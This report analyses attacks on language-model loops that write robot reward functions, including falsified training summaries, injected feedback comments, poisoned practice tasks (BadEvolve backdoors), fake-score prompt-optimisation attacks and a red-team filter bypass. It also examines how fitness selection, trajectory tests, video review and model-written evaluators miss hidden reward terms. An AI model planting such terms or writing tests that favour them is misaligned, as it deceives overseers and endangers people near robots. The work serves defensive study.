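A legitimate safety penalty for a rare state will also show up as a row of zeros if the reward function lists it properly, so the model may delete it even without an attacker.

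### Text in logs and comments

A summary made only of numbers leaves an attacker little room to insert an instruction, but most loops also pass some text back to the model. Text2Reward returns error messages, which may come from a third-party simulator. Eureka's summaries include component names, but these add little risk because the model wrote them and they already appear in the code.

A user's comment is a much better place for an attacker to put an instruction, because the model is supposed to follow it. In Eureka's humanoid runs with typed comments, the comment replaced the whole training summary, so the model had no measured values to check a false comment against. Ma and colleagues also drew only one reward function per round in those runs, so the loop had no other drafts to choose from. An attacker could take over the account of someone who gives feedback or tamper with the form that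 collects it.

### Reaching the training machine

Altering the logs usually requires access to the machine that runs the training. An attacker might get in through a flaw like the one found in Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's software for robot learning. Isaac Lab is the successor to Isaac Gym, the simulator that Eureka used, and NVIDIA recommends that Isaac Gym users move to it. According to NVIDIA's *CVE-2025-33210* (2025), the official record of the flaw, Isaac Lab rebuilt stored data into working objects without treating the data as untrusted, which might let an attacker run their own code.

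OSV's *CVE-2025-33210* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, lists 17 affected releases and gives version 2.3.0 as the fix. It rates the flaw's severity 9.0 out of 10. An attacker would need a low level of access and some action by a user. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation when NVIDIA published the flaw on 16 December 2025. The flaw has no particular connection with reward-writing loops.

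An attacker who can run code on the training machine has simpler options than a false summary, such as editing the reward function or replacing the trained policy. A false summary would suit an attacker who can change the logs but not the code, for example through an account on a service that stores training records. It would also leave less evidence than a direct edit, because the language model would have written the harmful reward function itself and the file would show no outside changes.

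### False scores in prompt optimisation

The experiment closest to testing a false training summary is in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, which studied loops that improve a system prompt, the standing instructions a language model receives before a user's request. In each step, the model answered ten requests, a separate model rated the answers, and an optimiser used the ratings to rewrite the system prompt. GPT-4.1 wrote both the answers and the new prompts. Most tests used an optimiser called TextGrad, and one repeated the main attack with another called Trace.

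All the requests in the main tests came from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The researchers used 100 for optimisation and 300 for testing. They started from a one-line system prompt, ran 50 steps, and measured the share of test requests that got a harmful answer. They then subtracted the starting share from the highest share at any step. They chose this pessimistic measure because a user might stop at any step.

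| What the attacker controlled | Score used by the loop | Harmful share at start | Highest share later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests only | Helpfulness | 0.07 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| Requests only | A different reward model | 0.08 | 0.24 | +0.16 |
| Requests only | Correctness | 0.08 | 0.27 | +0.18 |
| The scores, with TextGrad | Harmfulness, presented as helpfulness | 0.07 | 0.54 | +0.48 |
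| The scores, with Trace | Harmfulness, presented as helpfulness | 0.08 | 0.53 | +0.45 |
| Requests with fake scores | Helpfulness | 0.07 | 0.30 | +0.23 |
| Requests with fake scores | Correctness | 0.08 | 0.56 | +0.48 |
| Fake scores, 10% of requests poisoned | Helpfulness | 0.08 | 0.18 | +0.10 |
| Fake scores, with request boundaries marked | Helpfulness | 0.07 | 0.15 | +0.07 |

Some changes differ by 0.01 from the columns before them because of rounding.

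When the loop used the default measure for scoring, harmful requests alone made the system slightly safer. After the first batch, the optimiser rewrote the prompt to put safety first, although its only instruction was to increase helpfulness. Under the other two measures, the same requests made the system less safe.

Manipulated scores did far more damage. The optimiser still had instructions to increase helpfulness, but the scores it received measured harmfulness. It learned to write prompts that told the model to ignore safety rules, without the attacker having to explain this goal in words.

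The fake-score attack needed no access to the scoring model. The attacker added a made-up score to the text of each request, high for requests likely to draw a harmful answer and low for the others, and the optimiser treated these scores as real feedback. Under the correctness measure, the attack did about as much damage as full control of the scores. This result is the best available evidence about text injected into a training summary.

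Marking where each request began and ended reduced the rise from 0.23 to 0.07. The average helpfulness score stayed at 0.61, the same as without an attack, compared with 0.57 under the undefended attack. A reward-writing loop could mark its log text in the same way. That might stop the model from following instructions in the log, but it would not protect against altered numbers, because they appear where the genuine ones would.

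False scores chosen by an attacker also differ from random errors because they can push rewrites in a consistent direction. *Prompt reinforcing for long-term planning of large language models* (2025) describes a test that randomly flipped 20%, 40% and 60% of the outside evaluation signal in another prompt optimiser. A language model's comments on individual turns, written without access to that signal, partly made up for the errors. Independent feedback might help a reward writer as well, but the test did not include false scores chosen to steer the rewrites.

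### Poisoned practice tasks

An agent that learns from practice can also pick up a false lesson from the tasks themselves. In *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) attacked agents that attempt a set of tasks and then have a language model turn the experience into reusable written guidance, called skills. The attacker could add only 20 practice tasks by default, but chose the instruction and reference answer for each. All 20 contained the same extra instruction for what the agent should do whenever a trigger was present.

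The attack method, BadEvolve, first tries the poisoned tasks on a copy of the agent. It then checks whether the planted rule got into the skills, whether the agent loaded the right skill, whether it followed the rule, and whether that had the intended effect. A language model revises the extra instruction to fix whichever step failed, and BadEvolve undoes revisions that make things worse.

One version of BadEvolve was meant to make the agent add output chosen by the attacker to a correct answer. It succeeded in 79.6% of triggered tasks on average, across four kinds of self-improving agent and three benchmarks. Accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by only 1.1 percentage points on average. The attacker didn't need to know which language model the victim used. On two of the agents, tasks developed with a different model succeeded 84.6% of the time.

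The other version is closer to a false training summary, because the reference answers to the poisoned tasks were wrong and the agent got credit for mistakes. On questions about Wikipedia tables that the models would otherwise have answered correctly, the trigger then made Kimi-K2.5 fail 80.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fail 54.1%. The planted rule looked like a normal step in solving the problem.

However, written instructions gave the agent the rule, so the false answers rewarded the agent for following it but did not have to convey it. Even written instructions sometimes failed to get the rule into the skills. In one case, the agent followed the planted rule during practice, but the model that wrote the skills focused on errors in the answers and left the rule out.

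During BadEvolve's development, the attacker used a language model to rewrite text from feedback. When the feedback had no breakdown by step and every revision was kept, the attack succeeded 27.8% of the time, compared with 37.6% for a fixed, hand-designed attack. In Eureka too, the language model did worse when it received only an overall score. An attacker who wants to steer a rewrite would therefore probably gain more by falsifying the component values than by falsifying the fitness score alone.

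*Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) reports a related attack on a coding agent that rewrites its own tools. The researchers poisoned the benchmark that guided the agent's development and ran the agent for 12 generations. With both language models tested, the agent at least sometimes built tools that wrote insecure code, which didn't check websites' security certificates. Runs on the clean benchmark never produced such tools. The tools wrote insecure code always or by default, so the agent didn't have to learn a special condition for doing so. Two versions of another poisoned benchmark succeeded only once in producing tools that always wrote insecure code.

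### From a general push to a specific bonus

False scores worked well in prompt optimisation partly because the attacker's goal was simple. The optimiser could compare high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones and move towards fewer refusals. Over 50 steps it had up to 500 scored answers. By contrast, each summary given to Eureka's model covers one candidate, and each number in it is a component's average over all states.

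A state-conditioned bonus requires a variable, a threshold, an action and a size. In principle, 39 numbers could encode all of these, but nothing prompts the model to decode them. It uses them as evidence about existing reward terms. A false row can make a gripper term look too weak, but it can't easily lead the model to add a new bonus that applies only when a part is wedged against the left wall.

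False numbers in a training summary are more dangerous when the reward function already contains the condition an attacker needs. Text2Reward's staged rewards have many such conditions, and safety penalties often have one too. The attacker could then falsify the summary row named for a term to try to get the model to drop or shrink that term. They could also try to enlarge a planted bonus that had turned out too small, if the code listed it as a component.

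Injected text has none of these limits, since a sentence can specify the state, the action and the size. BadEvolve's success with conditional rules makes this seem plausible for reward code. However, its agents applied the rule directly, while a policy would have to learn it from the reward. A reward writer might also resist less than the prompt optimiser did when given harmful requests, because a bonus for an odd gripper position doesn't look unsafe.

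A first test of this reasoning would need little compute because it involves no robot training. Researchers could take a reward function from a public simulated task, with a legitimate penalty that applies in a single state, and ask a language model to rewrite it after reading one of five versions of its training summary. The first version would be accurate, and the second would contain random errors. The third would make the penalty's row look flat, and the fourth would make it look far too large. The fifth would combine accurate numbers with a planted request to add a harmless term that applies in a chosen state.

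The researchers would count how often the model drops, shrinks or enlarges the penalty and how often it adds a new term for the chosen state. About 100 rewrites per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 25%. False numbers should affect how the model changes the penalty, but only the planted request should make it add the new term more often. If false numbers alone led the model to add the new term, they would be far more dangerous than the existing evidence suggests.

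A second test would run the full loop and train policies on the resulting rewards. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) gives relevant advice from work with AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to revise programs and keeps the ones that score well. The scores were noisy, so the researchers evaluated each program with several random seeds. They also recommend tracking measures that the search isn't trying to improve. For a reward-writing loop, one such measure would be the robot's behaviour in episodes that start in the state covered by the penalty.

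## Does picking the best candidate remove a hidden term or keep it?

It is tempting to think that Eureka's competition for the highest fitness score also removes hidden terms. The reasoning goes like this:

1. A harmful term makes the policy perform worse.
2. The fitness score measures how well the policy performs.
3. So a candidate with a harmful term scores lower than its rivals, and the loop discards it.

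This argument holds for a term that does damage in ordinary episodes. Ranking by success rate would eliminate the reward function that taught the DoorKey agent to walk in circles. But the fitness score is an average over the states that come up in evaluation. If the trigger state is rare there, the second premise fails, and a candidate with the hidden term scores about as well as its rivals. The first premise can also fail if "performance" leaves out the harm, such as passing too close to a person.

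### How a rare failure affects the ranking

In the bin-picking example, the hidden term lowered the score by 0.005 points out of 100. Suppose one of 16 drafts contains a hidden term, and the drafts' scores otherwise follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points. The table shows that draft's chance of winning the round.

| Effect of the hidden term on the draft's score | Chance of winning |
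|---|---|
| Costs 2 points | 0.7% |
| Costs 0.5 points | 3.9% |
| Costs 0.005 points | 6.22% |
| None | 6.25% |
| Adds 0.5 points | 9.5% |

Selection loses 0.005 points, so it is neutral for practical purposes. Real comparisons between candidates can be much noisier than this one. *MLREF* tested one of Eureka's reward functions on a kettle task with five random seeds, and the success rate averaged 0.441 with a standard deviation of 0.376.

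Testing more episodes is of limited help. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) states that we need at least $1/\epsilon$ random episodes to be confident that a policy's failure rate is below $\epsilon$. That many are needed just to see a failure. Eureka's score is also a mean over many copies of the environment, so even if a part gets wedged in one copy out of 1,000, the other 999 dilute the result.

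Published attacks on other kinds of training show that a policy with a hidden behaviour may still score well. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) studied policies that learn by copying recorded behaviour, with no reward function. The attacker added a small red patch to some of the frames labelled with the "gas" action. Poisoning 5% of those frames, or 2.31% of the whole dataset, let the patch control the policy almost every time. The average task reward stayed roughly steady until the attacker had poisoned more than 70% of the gas frames. Below that level, a loop that ranked policies by task reward could have selected a backdoored one.

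Rathbun and colleagues call a backdoor stealthy if the backdoored policy performs about as well as a clean policy trained with the same algorithm. Picking the best-performing candidate therefore does little to favor or remove such a backdoor.

The length of training also matters. In *MLREF*'s experiments, each candidate trained for 3,000 epochs during the search, while the final reward function trained for 20,000. A policy might collect a rare bonus too seldom to learn from it in 3,000 epochs, but often enough in 20,000. The loop would then have chosen the reward function before the bad behaviour appeared.

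### How a term passes from round to round

Neutral selection matters more than it would if every round started from scratch, because the winning code goes into the next prompt and the model revises it to write new drafts. If code with a hidden term wins one round by luck, the model starts the next round from code that contains that term.

A simple model shows how this adds up. Let $P(n)$ be the chance that the winner of round $n$ contains the hidden term. Let $q$ be the chance that a draft contains it when the parent is clean, and $c$ the chance that a draft keeps it when the parent has it. Under neutral selection the winner is in effect a random draft, so the number of drafts drops out:

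$$P(n+1) = c\,P(n) + q\,\big(1-P(n)\big)$$

The first round has no parent, so $P(1)=q$. With the invented values $q=0.05$ and $c=0.9$, the chance goes from 5% to 9.3%, 12.9%, 15.9% and, in round five, about 19%. In the long run it settles where losses balance gains:

$$P = \frac{q}{q + 1 - c} = \frac{0.05}{0.15} = \frac{1}{3}$$

The result depends heavily on $c$.

| Chance of keeping the term ($c$) | Round 2 | Round 5 | Long run |
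|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, the same as from a clean parent | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 7.3% | 8.9% | 9.1% |
| 0.9 | 9.3% | 18.5% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 9.8% | 22.6% | 100% |

If the search starts from a human-written reward function that already contains the hidden term, $P(1)$ is 1. With $c=0.9$, the probability that the term is still there in round five is 68%.

### How often rewriting keeps old code

No experiment has measured $c$ for reward code, but studies of other rewriting loops suggest that it could be high. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, had language models repeatedly alter small programs for agents in a grid world and accepted every valid change, so selection played no part. In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the changes produced a program structure that had already appeared in the chain. Most of the variation came from swapping details, such as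 left for right, within the same template.

A conditional bonus might therefore keep its form while its threshold or size changes, which could be enough to disable it. The 93% is also not an estimate of $c$, because returning to an old structure is not the same as keeping a particular line.

*Lineage Is Memory* (Yang and Shi, 2026) compared two ways of improving prompts and small programs. One revised the best version so far, and the other revised the original each time. In one task, a model had to sort bank customers' questions into 12 categories whose names appeared only in the feedback on errors. The researchers told the model to copy useful facts from that feedback into the prompt. Accuracy reached 0.856 when the model revised the best version each time. When it revised the original, it kept only the four names in the first batch of feedback, and accuracy was 0.317.

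Those names raised the score, which favoured them both when the model wrote new versions and when the best version was selected. A neutral hidden term has neither advantage, so it could be kept less often.

A deleted term may also return. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of systems that use language models to improve programs for mathematics and programming contests. In the median run, about 30% of the lines the model added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, typically five iterations before. Many of these lines were probably ordinary code. Eureka's prompt includes only the latest winner, so the model would have to write a deleted term again from scratch. In a loop that also shows older candidates, the model could instead copy the term from one of them.

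### What the model leaves out

Eureka returns the best candidate from any round, but $P(5)$ describes only the last round's winner. If each round were equally likely to supply the best candidate, the chance that the output contains the term would be the average of the five rounds' values, about 12%. Ma and colleagues found that the best reward so far kept improving over the rounds, so the best candidate probably comes from later rounds more often, which would put the chance between 12% and 19%.

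Keeping the best candidate from all rounds affects only the final output. The next prompt still uses the latest round's winner, so saving a clean reward function in round two does not remove a hidden term from the code in round four.

The model also treats $q$ and $c$ as fixed. In practice, a poisoned comment might affect nearly all drafts or none, and the language model might keep a term for two rounds and then remove it after reading a new training summary. Finally, $P$ counts all terms in the code, even those too small to change what the policy does.

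### When selection removes the term

Selection is good at removing a hidden term that visibly lowers a draft's score. In the invented contest, a draft whose hidden term lowers its score by 2 points wins only 0.7% of the time, about a ninth as often as a neutral draft.

Testers can make the term's harm easier to detect by including more of the rare states. If one evaluation episode in ten started with a wedged part, the bin-picking term would lower the score by 0.5 points instead of 0.005. The draft containing it would win 3.9% of the time, and the long-run value of $P$ would fall from a third to about a sixth. Selection would still miss the term fairly often, because the other nine episodes dilute its effect on the score.

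It is hard to know which states to include. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* searched for situations that cause failures and, in its two test cases, found them with 198 and 3,100 times fewer samples than random testing. Such a search can improve selection only if the failures it finds count towards the fitness score.

Rewriting can also remove a term that selection misses. If the reward function lists a bonus for a rare state, the bonus appears as a row of zeros in the training summary, which gives the model a reason to discard it. If this made the model drop the term half the time, $c$ would be 0.5 and the chance in round five would be about 9%. An unlisted term has no row in the summary, so the model can't drop it for this reason.

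### When selection favours the term

Some hidden terms could raise the score. Suppose the attacker's bonus rewards any contact with the wall of the bin. Early in training, this might lead the robot to explore the edges, where it finds parts it would otherwise miss. Later, it might also encourage the robot to drag a wedged part along the wall. If the net gain is 0.5 points, the draft wins 9.5% of the time, and the long-run value of $P$ rises from a third to just over half.

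Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, describe a similar problem, which they call a capability ratchet, in agents that build their own tools. Once a dangerous tool has proved useful, it stays in the tool library for later generations. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) treats a candidate's usefulness and the evidence that it is safe as separate requirements for accepting a change. Eureka's selection step tests only usefulness, so a harmful term that improves the score is not checked for safety.

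Selection can also favor code that does well on the particular tests the loop uses. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored contest programs on private tests the search had not used. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, a program that had improved on the public tests lost 1,610 rating points on the private ones.

An attacker who can read the drafts and alter their scores could make a draft that contains the term win whenever there is one. With $q=0.05$, at least one of the 16 first drafts contains the term 56% of the time, but neutral selection would pick such a draft only 5% of the time. Over five rounds, the chance of getting at least one rises to 98%.

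### Restarting the search

Eureka doesn't pass code between its five runs, so a term that appears by chance in one run can't spread to the others. But if the term doesn't affect the score, the best of the five runs is as likely to contain it as any single run.

Restarts also do not remove a poisoned input, because all five runs use the same task description and environment code. If each run had a 15% chance of returning a reward function with the hidden term, there would be a 56% chance that at least one of the five did. An example library that saves code between runs would again let later runs inherit the term from earlier ones, much as some of EVOMAL's agents kept spreading malicious code after Wu and colleagues had removed the planted tools.

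A loop could instead return to the original prompt in every round. In the simple model, this keeps $P$ at 5%, but the loop loses much of its effectiveness. When Ma and colleagues replaced Eureka's first two rounds with a single batch of 32 first drafts, the results were worse. Yang and Shi found that revising the best version so far, instead of the original, raised accuracy by an average of 0.238 across seven tasks. Even with a summary of all the errors, starting from the original did worse than starting from the best version with only four errors shown.

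### Module pools

MLREF passes on a pool of named reward modules instead of a whole reward function. In each of nine rounds, the language model produces three versions of the pool, and the loop trains a policy on a reward function built from each version. The loop discards any version that scores more than 0.1 below the best result so far, then merges all the modules from the rest.

Merging could make a hidden term more persistent than it would be in Eureka. If each version has a 5% chance of introducing the term, the chance that at least one of the three does is

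$$1 - 0.95^3 \approx 0.14$$

A version doesn't have to be the best for its modules to enter the pool. Removing a module is harder, because if one version deletes it and another surviving version still has it, the merge puts it back. If each of the three versions independently deletes the module 10% of the time, all three delete it once in 1,000 rounds. If every version survives, the probability that the pool contains the term after nine rounds is about 75%, compared with 26% in the Eureka model with $c=0.9$.

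A module in the pool does no harm until MLREF uses it in a reward function, which can include at most five modules. MLREF ranks modules by combining the language model's judgement with the correlation between each module's reward and the policy's performance. It adds a bonus for modules it has rarely used, to keep exploring.

Suppose the pool has five ordinary modules, each with a correlation score of 0.8 and equal support from the language model. A sixth module contains only a rare bonus and scores zero on both measures. With MLREF's published settings, the exploration bonus would bring the sixth module into the reward function after the others had been used for two rounds. But its weight would be 0.004, compared with 0.2 for each of the others, so the rare bonus would have to be about 50 times larger to make up for the lower weight.

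An attacker could avoid this handicap by putting the term inside a useful module, such as one that rewards a secure grasp. The module would get its weight because of the useful part. Its code would stay the same from round to round unless the model modified, rewrote or deleted it, whereas Eureka's model writes out the whole function again each time.

MLREF also restores the previous pool if all three versions fall too far below the best result. This rollback would remove a new module that badly damaged performance, but a term that doesn't affect the score would never trigger it.

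Rollback can bring a hidden term back. Suppose all three versions delete the module containing it but score badly because of other changes. MLREF would restore the old pool, including that module. It would then prompt the language model to judge whether the differences between the two pools caused the drop in performance, and the model might wrongly attribute the drop to the deletion.

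## Which checks do the published loops have, and what do they let through?

Ranking by fitness score can miss a hidden term, but newer loops have other checks. In some, people compare videos of the trained policies. Others use programs to test reward functions on recorded behaviour before any training, or language models to watch the robot and grade it. Researchers built these checks to catch rewards that fail at the task, so the checks can miss a well-made hidden term in a reward that works.

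*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fitness score with human votes on pairs of videos. CARD, from *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024), can reject a reward function without training a policy on it. *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) designs rewards for robots that move through crowds and screens them in three stages, each requiring more computation than the last. LEARN-Opt, from *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, has a language model write the performance measures as well as the reward. RDA, from *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), grades each policy with a model that can interpret video.

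| Loop | Who or what scores | What a person sees | Does a person read the code? | What the loop stores for reuse | Does it authenticate inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | A fitness function that people supply | Nothing required; the robot's behaviour if a person types comments | No such step reported | Best candidate and its training summary, within one run | No such check reported |
| Text2Reward | The user | Videos and a learning curve | No, the user sees no code | Library of instructions and reward code | No such check reported |
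| REvolve | Ten people per generation | Pairs of short videos | No such step reported | Database of code, policies, scores and comments | No such check reported |
| CARD | A test on recorded trajectories, then training results | Nothing required | No such step reported | Dialogue history and trajectories | No such check reported |
| LEARN-Opt | Three programs that the language model writes | Nothing required | No such step reported | Best code, its results and the three programs | No such check reported |
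| EvoNav | Rules, then trained policies, which a language model ranks | Nothing required | No such step reported | A population of rewards and short written notes | No such check reported |
| MLREF | Task performance | Nothing required | No such step reported | Pool of reward modules | No such check reported |
| RDA | GPT-5, from videos | Nothing required | No such step reported | Best code, policy and written summary | No such check reported |

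None of the eight papers reports a step at which someone must read a reward function before a policy trains on it. None reports a way to verify who wrote the task description, the environment code, the stored examples or the logs. The people who run these loops can still open the files at any time, and the papers print and discuss some of the generated code. The released programs may do more than the papers describe.

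Text2Reward has no code review because Xie and colleagues wanted people with no knowledge of programming or reinforcement learning to be able to give feedback. Such users couldn't check the code even if they saw it.

### Tests that the code runs

Loops differ in how they handle code that crashes. Text2Reward and LEARN-Opt return the error to the language model and ask for a repair. CARD discards the draft and asks for a new one, because Sun and colleagues worry that a model fixing an error may also change the original logic. Discarding the draft also has a small security benefit, because it removes any copied bonus that a repair step might have adapted to the new task's variables.

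*MLREF* tries to prevent such errors by having the language model list the variables in the environment code, with their types and shapes, before it writes any modules. Later steps can use the list to catch undefined variables.

Code that passes these tests runs on the sample inputs, uses variables that exist and returns output of the right shape. Code with a hidden bonus can easily do the same. If the bonus is inside an if-statement for a rare state, a few sample inputs may never trigger it.

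### Tests on recorded trajectories

CARD also tests whether a reward function scores successes above failures. The loop keeps trajectories (records of the states and actions in an episode) from policies it trained earlier, each marked as a success or a failure, and scores them with the new code. In its strict form, the test requires

$$\min_{\tau \in \text{successes}} \frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_{t} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t) \;>\; \max_{\tau \in \text{failures}} \frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_{t} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)$$

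where $|\tau|$ is the number of steps in trajectory $\tau$. Sun and colleagues divide by the length because failed episodes tend to run longer and could collect more reward just by lasting. In practice, they accept a reward function if a large enough share of the successes outscore the failures. If it falls short, CARD skips training and reports the problem to the language model. The first round has no recordings to use, so it goes straight to training.

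This test could catch some hidden terms, such as a bonus that raises the scores of failed episodes above those of successful ones. In the bin-picking example, though, a robot that drags a wedged part along the wall still gets the part out. If the recordings count that as a success, the bonus raises the score of a successful trajectory, and the tampered reward passes more easily than the reward without the bonus. If no recording contains a wedged part, the bonus adds zero to every score and doesn't affect the result.

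After each training run, CARD shows the language model the trajectories with the highest and lowest returns. A trajectory with a huge bonus would be among the highest. In the bin example, however, dragging the part loses 5 points and earns 6, which raises the episode's return by only 1 point, or half a standard deviation. CARD also samples each trajectory at intervals, so it may miss a bonus given on a single step.

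CARD's code is easier to review than Eureka's because a person could read all of it. CARD generates one draft at a time and makes two rounds of improvements, whereas Eureka generates 16 drafts in each of five rounds. Sun and colleagues report that CARD's rewards still matched or beat the experts' on 10 of 12 manipulation tasks.

EvoNav's first stage uses recordings too. For each navigation scenario, simple rules rank a set of trajectories by success first, then progress, then collision avoidance. The program compares this ranking with the new reward's ranking using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, and averages the result over all frames and scenarios.

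Because the score is an average over scenarios, a rare hidden term barely changes it. If one scenario in 1,000 contained the trigger state, and the hidden term lowered the correlation there from 0.9 to −0.9, the overall score would fall by only 0.0018.

An attacker could also alter the recordings. Relabelling failures as successes, or removing every trajectory that contains a particular state, could change which rewards pass. Neither paper reports a check that the recordings are genuine.

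### What a high score can leave out

A high task score shows that a policy did well, on average, at whatever the score measures, but it can slightly overstate the policy's performance. When Ma and colleagues evaluated Eureka's final rewards, they saved ten versions of the policy during each training run and counted the best one. The result shows what the reward can achieve at some point in training, but the last version may behave differently.

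EvoNav's results show that a score can improve while something else gets worse, with no attacker involved. The table gives figures for simulated crowds in which people's behaviour varied at random. CrowdNav++ is an earlier method with a hand-written reward. Intrusion is the share of time the robot spends too close to people.

| Source of the reward | Reached the goal | Collided | Intrusion (lower is better) |
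|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdNav++ | 89.35% | 7.88% | 4.18 |
| Eureka | 86.71% | 10.03% | 7.26 |
| CARD | 91.35% | 6.12% | 7.20 |
| EvoNav | 93.22% | 4.47% | 7.71 |

EvoNav had the best success rate and the fewest collisions, but the robots from all three language-model methods intruded on people far more than the CrowdNav++ robot did. Zhao and colleagues recorded intrusion as a secondary measure, so readers can see the problem in their results. In the loop, a language model weighs several measures to rank the candidates, and it could accept more intrusion in exchange for fewer collisions. If a planted term made a robot pass too close to people in one kind of corridor, the model could easily accept the small rise in average intrusion for the same reason.

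Lee and colleagues found a similar gap when they reran Eureka on four whole-body tasks for a simulated humanoid. Eureka's policies succeeded 52% of the time, but when GPT-4.1 rated videos of the robot for how well it followed the instructions, the average was only 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one task, the instructions were to walk up to a package, stay in contact with it and push it to a goal, but the robot threw it. A score that depends only on where the package ends up would give the throw full marks.

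### What videos reveal

Video makes it easy to spot a robot throwing a package. When Lee and colleagues added video analysis to a version of Eureka, the average rating for following instructions on two tasks rose from 0.35 to 0.82. On the package task, RDA's policy reached full task success early in the search but had a rating of 0.30, because the robot was leaning its torso on the box. GPT-5 detected the poor hand contact and rewrote the reward so that moving the box was rewarded only while both hands touched it. The rating eventually rose to 0.68.

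The same example shows a weakness in the review. RDA gives GPT-5 the logged reward components along with the video, and GPT-5's comments on the robot's hands quoted low values of a component named for hand contact. A misleading component name could therefore throw off the video review too. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that current models have trouble with fine visual detail and can process only a limited amount of video.

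REvolve relies on human eyes. In each generation, ten people each compared 20 pairs of clips lasting 30 to 40 seconds, and ticked boxes for what they liked or wanted improved. The loop turned their choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, and used the ratings as fitness scores. Each generation produced 16 new reward functions. If the evaluators saw only the new policies, in equal shares, each policy appeared in

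$$\frac{10 \times 20 \times 2}{16} = 25$$

clips. If every clip came from a different episode, there would be about a 2.5% chance that any of the 25 episodes included a state that occurs once in 1,000. Even if a clip did show the misbehaviour, the policy might lose only one comparison out of 25, and checkboxes leave an evaluator little room to explain what went wrong.

Within those limits, the votes seem to have worked well. When a new group of evaluators compared the finished driving policies, REvolve's got a rating of 1575, compared with 1586 for a human driver and 1397 for a policy trained on an expert's reward.

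A video also can't show whether the code does what its comments claim. In an example reward function that Hazra and colleagues print, a comment calls for a heavy collision penalty, and the code subtracts 100. But the final lines clip the total to between −1 and 1, so a step with a collision gets a reward of −1 instead of about −100. Someone watching the car couldn't tell which reward was used. The clipping would limit an attacker, though, because no single step's reward could exceed 1.

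A policy can also keep unwanted behaviour it learned from a hidden term after the language model drops that term, and someone who read only the final reward function would not see the problem. This could happen in RDA, which may start training from the best policy of the previous round to save computing time. If a hidden term had shaped that policy, the next one would start with the same behaviour. Training without the term should weaken the behaviour, but only if the state that triggers it comes up often enough.

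### When a model writes its own test

LEARN-Opt has no human-written fitness score in its loop. One language-model agent reads the description of the system and the objective, then proposes a way to measure good performance. Another turns the proposal into Python and writes a function that ranks the candidates. In the published experiments, the loop does this three times, producing three analysis programs, and selects the candidate with the most votes.

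Voting helps if the programs make independent mistakes. If each had a 20% chance of backing the same bad candidate, the chance that at least two did would be

$$3(0.2)^2(0.8) + (0.2)^3 \approx 0.10$$

But if one compromised language model writes all three programs, their mistakes may not be independent. The model could write a reward with a hidden bonus, then write three measures that ignore the trigger state or even favour candidates with the bonus. LEARN-Opt tests whether the analysis code runs on sample data, but the paper reports no independent check on what the code measures.

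The researchers did use outside measures, such as the angle of a balanced pole or the forward speed of a humanoid, to evaluate the finished rewards. They chose one for each of five simulated tasks and averaged it over 128 parallel simulations. By these measures, the average LEARN-Opt run and the average Eureka run both did worse than the simulator's own reward on every task. The researchers recommend running the process several times and keeping the best result. To compare the results, a cautious user would still need a measure that the model didn't write.

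RDA has a similar weakness, because GPT-5 divides the task into steps, writes the reward for each step and grades the videos. A backdoor in GPT-5 could affect all three. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for the final ratings, so a different model checked the published results, though one from the same company. That check was outside the loop and did not affect which reward the loop selected.

In REvolve, Hazra and colleagues used unusual variable names and didn't tell GPT-4 which simulator they were using, to prevent it from reproducing reward code it had memorised. This would probably also disable a backdoor triggered by the simulator's name or one of its usual variable names.

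### Comparing with an expert's reward

Another possible check is to compare the generated reward with an expert's, but a large difference doesn't necessarily mean something is wrong. Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the expert's and still performed better, and a few correlated negatively. Ma and colleagues suggest that human rewards for hard tasks are less likely to be close to the best possible, which leaves more room for a different reward to perform better.

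An alarm based on low correlation would therefore go off for most of Eureka's honest rewards. It would also miss the bonus in the bin example. That bonus pays 6 points on about 0.0005% of steps. Suppose the honest reward varies from step to step with a standard deviation of 1 point, and that neither it nor the expert's reward has any connection with the trigger state. Adding the bonus would multiply the correlation between the two by about

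$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 6^2 \times 0.000005}} \approx 0.99991$$

The bonus would lower a correlation of 0.5 by less than 0.0001, so a generated reward that closely resembled the expert's could contain the bonus and still look reassuring.

### What a sandbox protects

Running reward code can also be a security risk, because a language model may have written it in response to text from strangers. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes a case from data analysis. The company's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, examined a library that turns plain-language questions into Python code. The library tried to filter out dangerous operations, but the team got past the filter by using functions that trusted packages had imported from elsewhere, and could then run its own commands on the computer.

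NVIDIA recommends treating all model-written code as untrusted and running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can access. The library's developers added a sandbox option and a language model that tries to judge whether code is safe. NVIDIA warns that attackers may still get past the model's check.

Its advice makes sense for reward-writing loops too. A sandbox can prevent reward code from stealing passwords, connecting to the internet or changing files elsewhere on the machine. But it doesn't stop a hidden term, which only reads variables the code has permission to read and uses them to compute part of the reward. The sandbox must return that reward, or the policy can't learn. The damage happens when a policy trained on it later controls a robot outside the sandbox.

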